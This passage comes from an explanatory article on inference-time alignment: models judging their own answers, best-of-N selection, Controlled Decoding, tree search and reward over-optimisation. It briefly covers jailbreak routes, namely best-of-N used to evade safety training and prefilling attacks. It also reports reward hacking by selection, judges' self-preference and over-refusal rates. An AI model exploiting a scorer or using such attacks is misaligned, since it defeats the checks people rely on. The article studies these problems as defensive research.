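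One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate verdict may therefore repeat a check the model has already made. But reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

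There is some evidence on the other side. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of models' solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, and the models then judged the same steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the difference suggests that the models noticed some of their own errors. (Where most steps are wrong, though, a model could also get this result by rejecting everything.)

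### How much can a noisy judge help?

Li and colleagues measured how often each model's verdict on harmfulness agreed with GPT-4's:

| Model family | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B or 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 52% | 60% | 81% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2 | 52% | 61% | not tested | 98% |

These are base models, so LLaMA-2 70B reached 98% without any preference training.

We can work out what such a judge should achieve. Suppose a share p of the model's answers is harmless, and the judge is right with probability a, whether the answer is harmless or harmful. If the software draws answers until one passes, the probability that this answer is harmless is

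pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

LLaMA 30B gave harmless answers about 82% of the time, and its verdicts were 81% accurate. At these rates, 820 of 1,000 answers are harmless, and the judge passes 664 of them. It also passes 34 of the 180 harmful ones, so 95% of the 698 answers that pass are harmless. With a judge that is right 52% of the time, 426 harmless and 86 harmful answers pass, so only 83% of the passing answers are harmless. When the judge's accuracy a is 0.5, the formula returns p, the share of harmless answers before selection, so selection does not improve it.

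Repeated verdicts help because each one multiplies the odds that an answer is harmless by a/(1 − a), provided that its errors are independent of those in earlier verdicts. For a judge with 52% accuracy, this factor is only 1.08, but it compounds over several verdicts. RAIN's gain of about five percentage points for LLaMA 7B is roughly what three independent verdicts would achieve. For LLaMA 30B, the formula predicts 95% harmless answers after a single verdict, a little below the 97% that RAIN reached with many.

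### Why the favourite of 500 answers did worse

When the models selected one of 500 complete answers, LLaMA 7B's harmlessness stayed at 64.4% and LLaMA 30B's rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. That last figure is well below the 95% that the formula predicts for a filter that needs fewer than two drafts on average.

Poor judging is a more likely explanation for the 30B model's harmful choices than the one Li and colleagues suggest, that the space of possible answers is too large to search by random sampling. If 82% of the model's answers are harmless, then 500 drafts contain about 410 harmless ones on average. A few questions may almost never produce a harmless answer, but for most questions the model had plenty to choose from and still chose a harmful one too often.

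A possible reason is that the judge was too lenient. The formula assumes that it makes mistakes equally often on harmless and harmful answers, but judges with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose, using invented rates, that the judge approves 90% of harmless answers and 60% of harmful ones. With 82% of answers harmless, its accuracy is still 81%, but only 87% of the answers it approves are harmless, which is close to the measured figure. Even a judge that approved everything would have scored 82%, slightly better than LLaMA 30B did, if the texts in the accuracy test were harmless as often as the model's usual answers.

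The judge and the generator also share their errors, because they are the same model. If a model has wrongly learned that two cleaning products are safe to mix, it may recommend mixing them and then approve the recommendation. Drawing 500 answers doesn't help if most of them contain the same mistake. Lu and colleagues found evidence of this between different models. A judge accepted wrong solutions more often when its own solutions more closely resembled those of the model it was judging.

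Picking the highest-scoring answer can also do worse than returning a random answer that passes a filter. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful but gets the judge's highest score. The filter will return a harmful answer only once or twice in 100 questions. But 500 drafts have a 99% chance of containing at least one, so picking the highest-scoring draft will return a harmful answer nearly every time. Song, Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when models compared their own answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally brought a smaller gain than the last, which they attribute to surviving answers that won because of the judge's errors.

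It is unclear how much this contributed to the shortfall of RAIN's baseline, because Li and colleagues don't explain how the model selected its best answer. If they used RAIN's evaluation question, each answer could score only −1, 0 or +1. Hundreds of drafts would then tie for first place, and the selected answer would be little different from a random answer that passes, so leniency and shared errors would have to explain most of the shortfall.

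### Self-preference bias

A model that judges answers may also favour its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text from people or other models that human annotators consider equally good. All three models tested recognised their own writing more often than chance, and the better a model was at this, the stronger its self-preference. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) propose a simpler cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Compared with human raters, models gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so a preference for familiar text would look like a preference for its own.

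A model's bias toward its own answers is difficult to measure because a strong model may prefer them for being better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate bias from justified preference. On a mathematics test, when exactly one of two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Larger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they tended to choose it over the correct answer more often.

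In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that such figures exaggerate the bias. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it difficult, so it may choose badly even when its own answer isn't involved. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge choose again. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 5 percentage points.

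With this control, measured self-preference fell by about 90% on average, and around half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was larger in bigger models. On open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no bias, but the bias was 5 points at 7B, 9 at 14B and 12 at 32B.

A model's preference for its own text over other models' text should matter little in self-selection, because the model wrote all the candidates and any bonus for authorship applies to every one. It can still make the model too lenient when deciding whether an answer is acceptable at all. A preference for familiar text is a bigger problem because it favours the candidates the model was most likely to write anyway, while selection is meant to move the model away from its usual behaviour. ICDPO's score should be less affected, since it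 subtracts each answer's ordinary log-probability.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that it does, and that longer reasoning helps more. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for question difficulty. Swapping the order of the answers, a common practice, corrects a preference for the first or second position but not for familiar text. Using a judge from a different model family is the most reliable remedy in these studies, but the method is then no longer self-selection.

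### Can a model select for a value it does not represent?

The evidence so far leads to a more basic objection to self-selection, which is that the judge can use only the distinctions its weights already encode. If the weights encode nothing about what makes an answer good by some standard, the model's verdicts will be unrelated to that standard, and selection won't change the share of good answers. If they encode the standard wrongly, so that a is below 0.5, selection makes the answers worse. A model with no information about tenancy deposits, for instance, can't pick out the lawful advice from ten confidently worded drafts. Generating more drafts and verdicts with the same frozen model can't supply the missing information, though fine-tuning or an external scorer could.

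The usual argument that a model can judge its own outputs follows the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models seldom lack the relevant knowledge and that most bad answers come from failing to express it. Pretraining text contains many discussions of what is rude, dangerous or unfair, so on this view the model only needs to draw on knowledge it already has. Li and colleagues rely on this argument when they claim that a model's capacity for alignment is "entirely self-contained".

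Whether a model knows enough to judge its own outputs seems to depend on its size. LLaMA-2 70B judged harmlessness with 98% accuracy, measured against GPT-4, and it could not have agreed so closely without some grasp of harm. The 7B models' accuracy of 52% suggests that they lack this knowledge, but they may instead have failed to understand the question or the answer format.

Davidson and colleagues observed both situations when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout. Early in training, the models could neither confirm a fact nor state it, which is consistent with the objection. They then learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and selection could help during that period. Later, most of the models could do both.

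The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. For lottery numbers, which few web pages repeat, the models were not reliable at both tasks for any year. Extra reasoning did not close the gap.

This result may differ from the near-zero gap that Song, Zhang and colleagues found on trivia because the two experiments used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues made up the false scores, whereas Song, Zhang and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes. A model may easily reject an error from another source and still accept its own. The basketball result therefore shows that a model can contain more information than it expresses, but not that self-selection would recover this information.

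A model can also learn to judge itself better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), researchers trained models only to judge their own solutions, and the models became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. This suggests that judging and solving draw on much the same abilities. However, the training changes the model's weights, so it can't be used on a model that has to stay frozen.

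These results don't show whether a model can judge its own outputs well on values that are more contested or less common than harmlessness. People write a great deal about violence and crime, but far less about what counts as respectful in a small community or how blunt a particular user wants a model to be. RAIN's accuracy table could not reveal errors that LLaMA and GPT-4 share, because GPT-4 supplied the reference labels. The newer tests on reasoning models cover mathematics, logic and knowledge, so it is also unclear how well those models judge harm in their own answers.

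A developer can test how well a model judges its own answers before relying on its judgment. People label a sample of the model's answers as acceptable or not, and the model judges the same answers once. The developer then compares the share of acceptable answers among those the model approved with the share in the whole sample. If the two shares are about the same, self-selection is unlikely to help. Lu and colleagues ran a similar check on questions with known answers, and it predicted fairly well how much a judge would improve accuracy with up to ten attempts per problem.

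## How does an external scorer select what a model says?

A separate scorer can supply information that the frozen model lacks, and it may not share the model's mistakes. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N sampling. The frozen model generates N complete answers to a prompt, the scorer scores each one, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. For the tenant's question, a reward model might give 16 answers scores between −2 and 3, and the tenant would see only the answer that scored 3.

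### How far best-of-N moves a model

The effect of this selection depends only on how the answers rank. Let u be the share of the model's usual answers that score no higher than a given answer, so u is 0.5 for a middling answer and close to 1 for one of the best. In a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, which means that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by

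N · u^(N−1)

With N = 4, the best answers become four times as probable, a middling answer becomes half as probable (4 × 0.5³), and the worst answers almost disappear. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns gives a formula for the KL divergence from the original model:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. It grows with the logarithm of N, while the model has to generate N answers.

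Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that N drafts rarely include the same one twice, as with most long answers. It can be far too high when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the scorer prefers "yes". At most, selection can make the model always answer "yes", which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 for N = 16, and its value keeps rising with N. Researchers who used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N had moved the model, and the method's real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as they reported.

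Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N can beat the original model in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons when the same scorer's ratings decide the winner. The original model's one answer and the N candidates are all drawn from the same model, so the original model's answer is the best of the N + 1 with probability 1/(N + 1).

| N | Bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate | Bound on reversed KL divergence |
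|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 58.8 |

A scorer that assigned every answer a random number would also reach these win rates. A high win rate measured by the same scorer that selected the answers is therefore no evidence that they improved, and researchers need a different judge to find out. Selection works just as well for a harmful goal, and Beirami and colleagues note that attackers have used best-of-N to get past models' safety training.

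The last column gives the KL divergence with the roles of the two models reversed, using a formula from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). It averages over the original model's answers instead of the selected ones, so it is large when selection nearly eliminates answers that the original model often gives. With N = 16, the returned answer comes from the lower half of the ranking about once in 65,000 prompts. Best-of-N can therefore remove much of a model's variety even when the usual KL divergence is modest.

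### Why best-of-N comes close to the optimum

The ideal model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. The best-of-N factor has the same form, because u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1)·log u). Best-of-N is therefore exactly the ideal model for the reward log u and β = 1/(N − 1). This reward preserves the scorer's ranking but changes the distances between scores.

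Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-N is also ideal for the scorer's original reward. The rewards must have a maximum, and the share of answers scoring below a given level must fall exponentially as that level drops. Real language has a finite vocabulary, so best-of-N never matches the ideal exactly, but in their example the difference shrinks with the square of the number of possible outputs.

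For other rewards, the known results concern very long answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that best-of-N approaches the ideal model as answers grow longer, assuming that tokens are independent of each other and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that add up scores for neighbouring pieces of text.

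Both proofs require N to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the allowed KL divergence is 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 drafts (exp(10)). The proofs also measure the difference per token, so a difference over the whole answer can remain. They make the success of best-of-N less surprising, but they don't prove that best-of-16 is close to optimal on real prompts.

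A toy model with three possible outputs provides some evidence for small N. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N and the ideal model gave the outputs noticeably different probabilities but had almost the same win rate at the same KL divergence.

They also compared best-of-N with sampling drafts until one passes a threshold. If a quarter of drafts pass, this takes four on average, and the formulas give a win rate of 87.5% and a divergence of 1.39. Best-of-4 uses the same number of drafts and wins 80% of the time, with a divergence of 0.64. Best-of-10 has about the same divergence as the threshold method and wins 91% of the time. A threshold therefore improves the reward more per draft than best-of-N does, but less for a given divergence.

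When the scorer is imperfect, always choosing the highest-scoring answer risks over-optimisation. Soft best-of-N reduces this risk by picking one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If three drafts score 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, it returns them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the ideal model for the scorer's reward, whereas ordinary best-of-N increasingly concentrates on the highest scores.

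### The value of an unfinished answer

In best-of-N, the model must complete every draft before the scorer can reject any, even those that open poorly. Controlled Decoding scores each answer while it is still unfinished, using the average reward the answer would get if the frozen model completed it without further help.

Suppose when the model continues from "Start by writing to", 80% of its endings earn a reward of +1 and 20% earn −1. The value of this opening is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It depends on the model as well as the text, so an opening that a lawyer could turn into excellent advice has a low value if this model usually continues it badly.

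Generating many endings for every opening to estimate its value would be too slow, so Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer to predict that value. They compared two ways to train the scorer.

The first is regression on final rewards, which they call CD-FUDGE after an earlier method. The frozen model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the prefix scorer learns to predict this score from every unfinished version of the answer. Training minimises the squared error

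½ · Σₜ (V(first t tokens) − r)²

Here V is the prediction and r is the final reward. Predicting the average reward minimizes the squared error, so with enough answers from the frozen model, V should approach the true value. But each answer shows only one possible ending, so "Start by writing to" may have a target of +1 in one training example and −1 in the next, which makes training noisy.

The second method, CD-Q, uses the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. If the answer isn't finished, its value is the average of the values one token later:

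V(text) = Σ p(token) · V(text + token)

If the answer is finished, its value is the reward. During training, the software computes the right-hand side from the prefix scorer's current predictions and moves the scorer's prediction for the shorter text towards the result. Over many examples, this spreads information about rewards from the ends of answers back to their beginnings.

CD-Q averages over all possible next tokens instead of relying on a single ending. It can also learn from answers the frozen model didn't write, although training still needs the frozen model's token probabilities. But its training targets are predictions, so errors at later tokens can spread to earlier ones.

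### Steering each token

The simplest way to use the prefix scorer is to adjust the probability of every possible next token. Mudgal and colleagues set a goal for each token, which is to maximise λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence from the frozen model's next-token probabilities. They proved that the best new probability is proportional to

p(token) · exp(λ · V(text + token))

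The parameter λ controls the strength of the steering. Suppose the answer so far is "You should", only three next tokens are possible, and λ = 1. The numbers are invented:

| Next token | Original probability | Value | Probability × exp(value) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change | 0.6 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| write | 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.79, and dividing each entry by this total gives the new probabilities. "Change", which probably leads to changing the locks, falls from 60% to 28%, and "write" rises from 10% to 34%. The average value rises from −0.5, which is also the target CD-Q would use for "You should", to about 0.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30. With λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and with λ = 3 the probability of "write" would be 86%.

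This rule is optimal for one token at a time, but not for the whole answer. The value is calculated as if the frozen model will finish the answer alone, but the software will keep steering it. The ideal rule for the whole answer multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings. For example, an opening that leads to a reward of +2 or −2 with equal probability has a value of 0, so with λ = 1 the token rule gives it a factor of 1, the same as an opening that always earns 0. With β = 1, the whole-answer rule gives it a factor of about 3.8, because later steering can favour the good endings.

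### Choosing between blocks

Controlled Decoding can also select longer pieces of text. In blockwise selection, the frozen model generates K continuations of M tokens each. The software keeps the one the prefix scorer rates highest and repeats the process from there until the answer is complete. If M is longer than the whole answer, this is the same as best-of-N with N = K, except that a prefix scorer rates the answers.

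Suppose an answer has 128 tokens, with K = 4 and M = 32. The software makes four choices, and the model generates 16 blocks, the same amount of text as four complete answers. Each choice can add to the divergence, so the bound grows with the number of blocks:

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) · (number of blocks)

The number of blocks is the length of the answer divided by M, rounded up. With four blocks, the bound is 4 × 0.64 ≈ 2.5, about the same as for best-of-33. Halving the block size to 16 tokens doubles the bound to 5.1 without generating any more text. Blockwise selection can therefore shift a model's output much more than best-of-N for the same amount of generation, but the quality of the answer depends on how well the scorer rates unfinished text.

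### What Controlled Decoding achieved

Mudgal and colleagues first used answer length, which a program can measure perfectly, as the reward. The frozen model and the prefix scorer were both small PaLM 2 models. Blockwise selection with CD-Q and K = 6 produced answers about as long as best-of-50 did, at a similar KL divergence. This result is the clearest support for their claim that blockwise selection can match best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. For both methods, they used upper bounds on the divergence instead of measuring it directly. The figures are plausible, since three blocks with K = 6 give a bound of 2.88, compared with 2.93 for best-of-50.

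Blockwise selection did much worse with a scorer trained with CD-FUDGE than with one trained with CD-Q, probably because the CD-FUDGE scorer's predictions of length were much noisier. When Mudgal and colleagues steered every token instead, both scorers worked well.

Human preferences were harder to predict than length. When a larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and harmlessness, steering each token improved the answers only a little. Blockwise selection improved them substantially with either training method, but neither version matched best-of-N. CD-Q also fell short of best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts.

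The prefix scorer was probably the weak point. In a test on pairs of complete answers from held-out data, the reward model had 71% accuracy in picking the answer people preferred, compared with 63% for the two prefix scorers and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the prefix scorers' low accuracy to noise in the training data. Unfinished answers, which the test did not include, are probably harder to judge.

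Larger blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. This makes sense because small blocks require more choices, each based on less new text. Mudgal and colleagues stopped at blocks of 32 tokens because the method would lose its efficiency advantage over best-of-N with longer blocks.

They also tested whether a prefix scorer trained for one model works with another. They moved the length scorer to PaLM 2-S and the helpfulness and harmlessness scorer to PaLM 2-XS, without retraining either. Both performed about as well as best-of-N on the new models. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since the value of an opening depends on how a particular model would finish it. All the models belonged to one family and may have continued the same openings in similar ways, so the experiment doesn't show that a scorer would transfer to an unrelated model.

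Combining rewards is easier to justify mathematically. Because a value is an average, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values. The software can therefore add the weighted predictions of two prefix scorers and change the weights for each request. Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made answers longer, so Mudgal and colleagues used this method to add a penalty for length. The penalty kept the length close to the original but lowered the win rate.

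### Token-level guidance and tree search

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) sorts later methods by whether they act on single tokens, segments or complete answers. ARGS, a token-level method, uses a reward model to help choose each token. However, ordinary reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for partial answers may be unreliable. GenARM avoids this problem by training a reward model to score each next token directly.

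In Lin and Zhang's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ARGS improved on ordinary generation but did worse than best-of-64. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers average helpfulness scores of 8.03 for ordinary generation, 8.12 for ARGS and 8.67 for best-of-64.

Tree-search methods such as TreeBoN keep several unfinished answers at each step, whereas blockwise selection keeps only one. In a typical tree search, the software keeps the four best openings and has the model continue each in four ways. The scorer compares all 16 results, and the software keeps the best four. An opening that ranked second at first can still win if it leads to better text, but the model has to generate more candidates at each step. DeAL also treats generation as a search, and lets users supply their own scoring functions.

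### Searching harder at the beginning

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) that more of the search should go to the opening of an answer than to the rest. Their method, AdaSearch, varies the number of candidates from block to block. Ordinary blockwise selection might generate three candidates for each of four blocks, while AdaSearch generates six for the first block, then three, two and one, for the same total of 12. They score candidates with a ready-made reward model, so they don't train a prefix scorer.

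Researchers compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 on eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same computing budget. GPT-4.1 judged each method's answers against the tested model's ordinary answers on 300 prompts. AdaSearch had a higher win rate than best-of-30 for every model on both harmlessness tests. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, its lead ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate was 78% with AdaSearch and 69% with best-of-30.

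The evidence that the opening matters most is less consistent. The reward model's scores for different candidates varied most in the first block, and this variance fell by 46% in the second, which supports the idea. But first-block scores were also the worst predictors of the finished answer's score. AdaSearch therefore searches most where the scorer is least reliable, and some of the variation it exploits may be noise.

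In a harmlessness test on DeepSeek 7B, the average reward-model score was 0.23 when the software generated most candidates early, 0.22 when it generated most of them late, and 0.20 when it divided them equally. These scores also suggest that the opening is not decisive, because if it were, the late schedule should have scored lowest.

The schedule had a clearer effect on tree search. On the helpful-harmless data, Llama 3.1 8B won 82% of comparisons when the search used more candidates early, 78% when it used equal numbers throughout, and 75% when it used more candidates late.

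Quamar and colleagues also report that small models with AdaSearch beat Llama 405B, a model more than 50 times their size. This result is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Mistral 7B won 77% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers with best-of-30 and 80% with AdaSearch, so the two methods seem nearly equal. But against Llama 405B, it won 42% with best-of-30 and 74% with AdaSearch. Also, no scorer selected Llama 405B's answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a scorer can make up for a smaller model.

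### Using the gradient of the reward

All the selection methods described so far depend on the frozen model to generate a good candidate. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, also uses the reward model to suggest tokens. Because a reward model is a neural network, it has a gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a different token appeared at a given position.

GGRO intervenes only where the frozen model is uncertain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and higher when the probability is spread over many. One threshold they tested is 1.5, equivalent to an even choice between about 4.5 tokens. When the entropy passes the threshold, the software inserts the token that the gradient suggests will raise the reward most, and the frozen model continues from there until it next becomes uncertain. The software repeats this several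 times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would choose the token that lowers the reward most, so this description follows the method's stated aim.)

Lin and Zhang's hardest safety test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer and the model has to continue it. The attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 54% of the time with ordinary generation, 34% with best-of-64 and 26% with GGRO. When they removed the gradient from GGRO and drew the candidates from the frozen model instead, the success rate rose to 38%. This suggests that the inserted tokens led to safe continuations that the model rarely produced by itself.

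GGRO was much less beneficial in ordinary use. Its average helpfulness score was 8.75, barely above the 8.67 for best-of-64. It also refused 3.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6% for ordinary generation. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, GGRO lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 59%.

### When the expert is another language model

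The external expert can also be a language model. It may judge the frozen model's answers, as a reward model does, or write part of the text.

Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, use a language model's judgement to decide how strongly to steer. The frozen model first answers the question normally, and GPT-4.1 rates the answer from 1 to 100. The software turns this score S into a strength between 0 and 1:

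a = 2 / (1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 1

A perfect score of 100 gives a strength of 0, a score of 50 gives 0.46, and a score of 20 gives 0.96. The model then answers again with an alignment instruction in its prompt. The software exaggerates the instruction's effect much as OPAD does, making each token's new probability proportional to

p₁ · (p₁ / p₀)^(k·a)

As before, p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities with and without the instruction. The constant k sets the maximum strength, and the outside score determines how much of it to apply. SDA also chooses tokens less randomly when the instruction changes the probabilities a lot.

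Xia and Deng tested SDA on eight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Against the original model, the share of comparisons SDA won minus the share it lost averaged 61 percentage points for helpfulness, 28 for honesty and 11 for harmlessness on the full test sets. Their headline figures for helpfulness and honesty are slightly higher because they exclude questions on which the original model produced gibberish or irrelevant text. Because the baseline was the original model, the gain may come partly from the instruction itself. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, which may favour SDA because it uses GPT-4.1's scores to set the steering.

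LLM-Blender, a system from 2023, combines answers from several language models. A separate model ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs, and another writes a new answer based on the best ones. The answers are likely to vary more than drafts from a single model, so the ranking model has a wider range to choose from.

In Guided Speculative Inference, a small model writes the candidates and a large one helps to check them. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, designed it for problems that a model solves in steps. For each step, the small model writes several candidates, and a reward model scores them. The software then adjusts each score according to how probable the large model finds the text:

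adjusted score = r + β · log(p_large / p_small)

The software chooses a candidate by soft best-of-N, using the adjusted scores. If the chosen candidate's adjusted score is below 0.5, the software discards it, and the large model writes new candidates for that step. Suppose β = 0.05 and a candidate has a reward of 0.8, but the large model assigns it a probability 55 times lower than the small model does. Its adjusted score is 0.8 − 0.05 × ln 55 ≈ 0.6, so the software keeps it. If the probability were 3,000 times lower, the score would be about 0.4, and the software would discard the candidate.

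The adjustment lets the small model's candidates replace the large model's. As the number of candidates grows, the selected steps approach what the ideal aligned version of the large model would produce, as long as the small model can generate everything the large one can.

Geuter and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. With 16 candidates per step, the software accepted 92% of the small model's steps. Together, the models completed 51% more steps per second than the large model did with ordinary soft best-of-N, but their accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. The large model sometimes rejected correct steps because it would have worded them differently. The tests covered only mathematics, science and other technical questions, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for preferences, where wording matters more.

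Nudging also combines a small model with a large one, but here the small model is the one with alignment training. As Lin and Zhang describe it, a large base model writes most of the answer. Whenever its most probable next token has a low probability, the small aligned model supplies a few words, and the large model then continues. For the tenant, the small model might supply "First, check", and the large model would fill in the relevant law. No reward model is needed, because the small model's words already reflect the preferences it learned in training. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the large model contributes the knowledge and the small one mainly contributes the style. The small model still has to be fine-tuned, but this takes much less compute than fine-tuning the large one.

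## What goes wrong when a scorer is optimised too hard?

Selecting by score helps only as long as high-scoring answers are good. A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it overrates some answers, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls even as the score keeps rising.

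### Why the top answer tends to be overrated

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Similarly, best-of-N may pick an answer because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and more drafts give the scorer more chances to make a large error.

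Generating more drafts makes a rare flaw more likely to end up in the chosen answer, as in the earlier example of a model judging 500 of its own drafts. If one answer in 100 cites an invented law and the scorer ranks any such answer first, the tenant gets bad advice 15% of the time with 16 drafts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and 63% of the time with 100.

We can also work out the average quality of the returned answer. Suppose that the scorer ranks the other 99% of answers correctly, that their quality rises evenly from 0 to 0.99, and that flawed answers are worth 0. The average is then

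N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1)

This gives 0.49 for a single draft, 0.81 for nine or ten, 0.79 for 16 and 0.36 for 100. Choosing among 100 drafts with a scorer that judges 99% of answers correctly is therefore worse than taking a single draft.

Some kinds of error don't have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a scorer whose rating is the true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer's expected quality is half its score, with both measured from the average. In standard deviations of true quality, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 on average and be worth 1.25, and the highest-scoring of 100 will score about 3.5 and be worth 1.8. More drafts still improve the chosen answer, but by only half as much as the score rises.

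Quality falls only if the scorer's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. This can happen when selection favours answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn to reward length, and then favour answers that are far too long.

### Gao and colleagues' law

To find where quality peaks, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings would cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on RLHF. They used its scores to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these preferences. They used each small model to select answers from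 a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, and counted the gold model's score as the true reward.

For best-of-N, the true reward followed a simple law:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose reward is set to zero. The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N reaches that divergence with about 147 drafts, according to the usual formula.

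| N | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, 16 drafts give 90% of the possible gain, and quality falls slowly after the peak. A developer who generates only a few dozen drafts would never reach the decline. With a worse scorer, β is larger and quality peaks earlier. If β were 0.5, quality would peak at a divergence of 1, or about six drafts.

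Gao and colleagues proposed the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their selections lost less quality to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Selection improved the answers of a 6-billion-parameter model less than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The risk of over-optimisation therefore seems to depend more on the scorer than on the frozen model that writes the answers.

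Fine-tuning carries the same risk. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall under reinforcement learning too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the smaller scorers, so it may have shared some of their mistakes, and the experiment could not detect those. The experiment also leaves out cases where people's choices do not reflect what they want. The law therefore describes the general pattern of over-optimisation better than it predicts a safe N for real users.

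### Coverage

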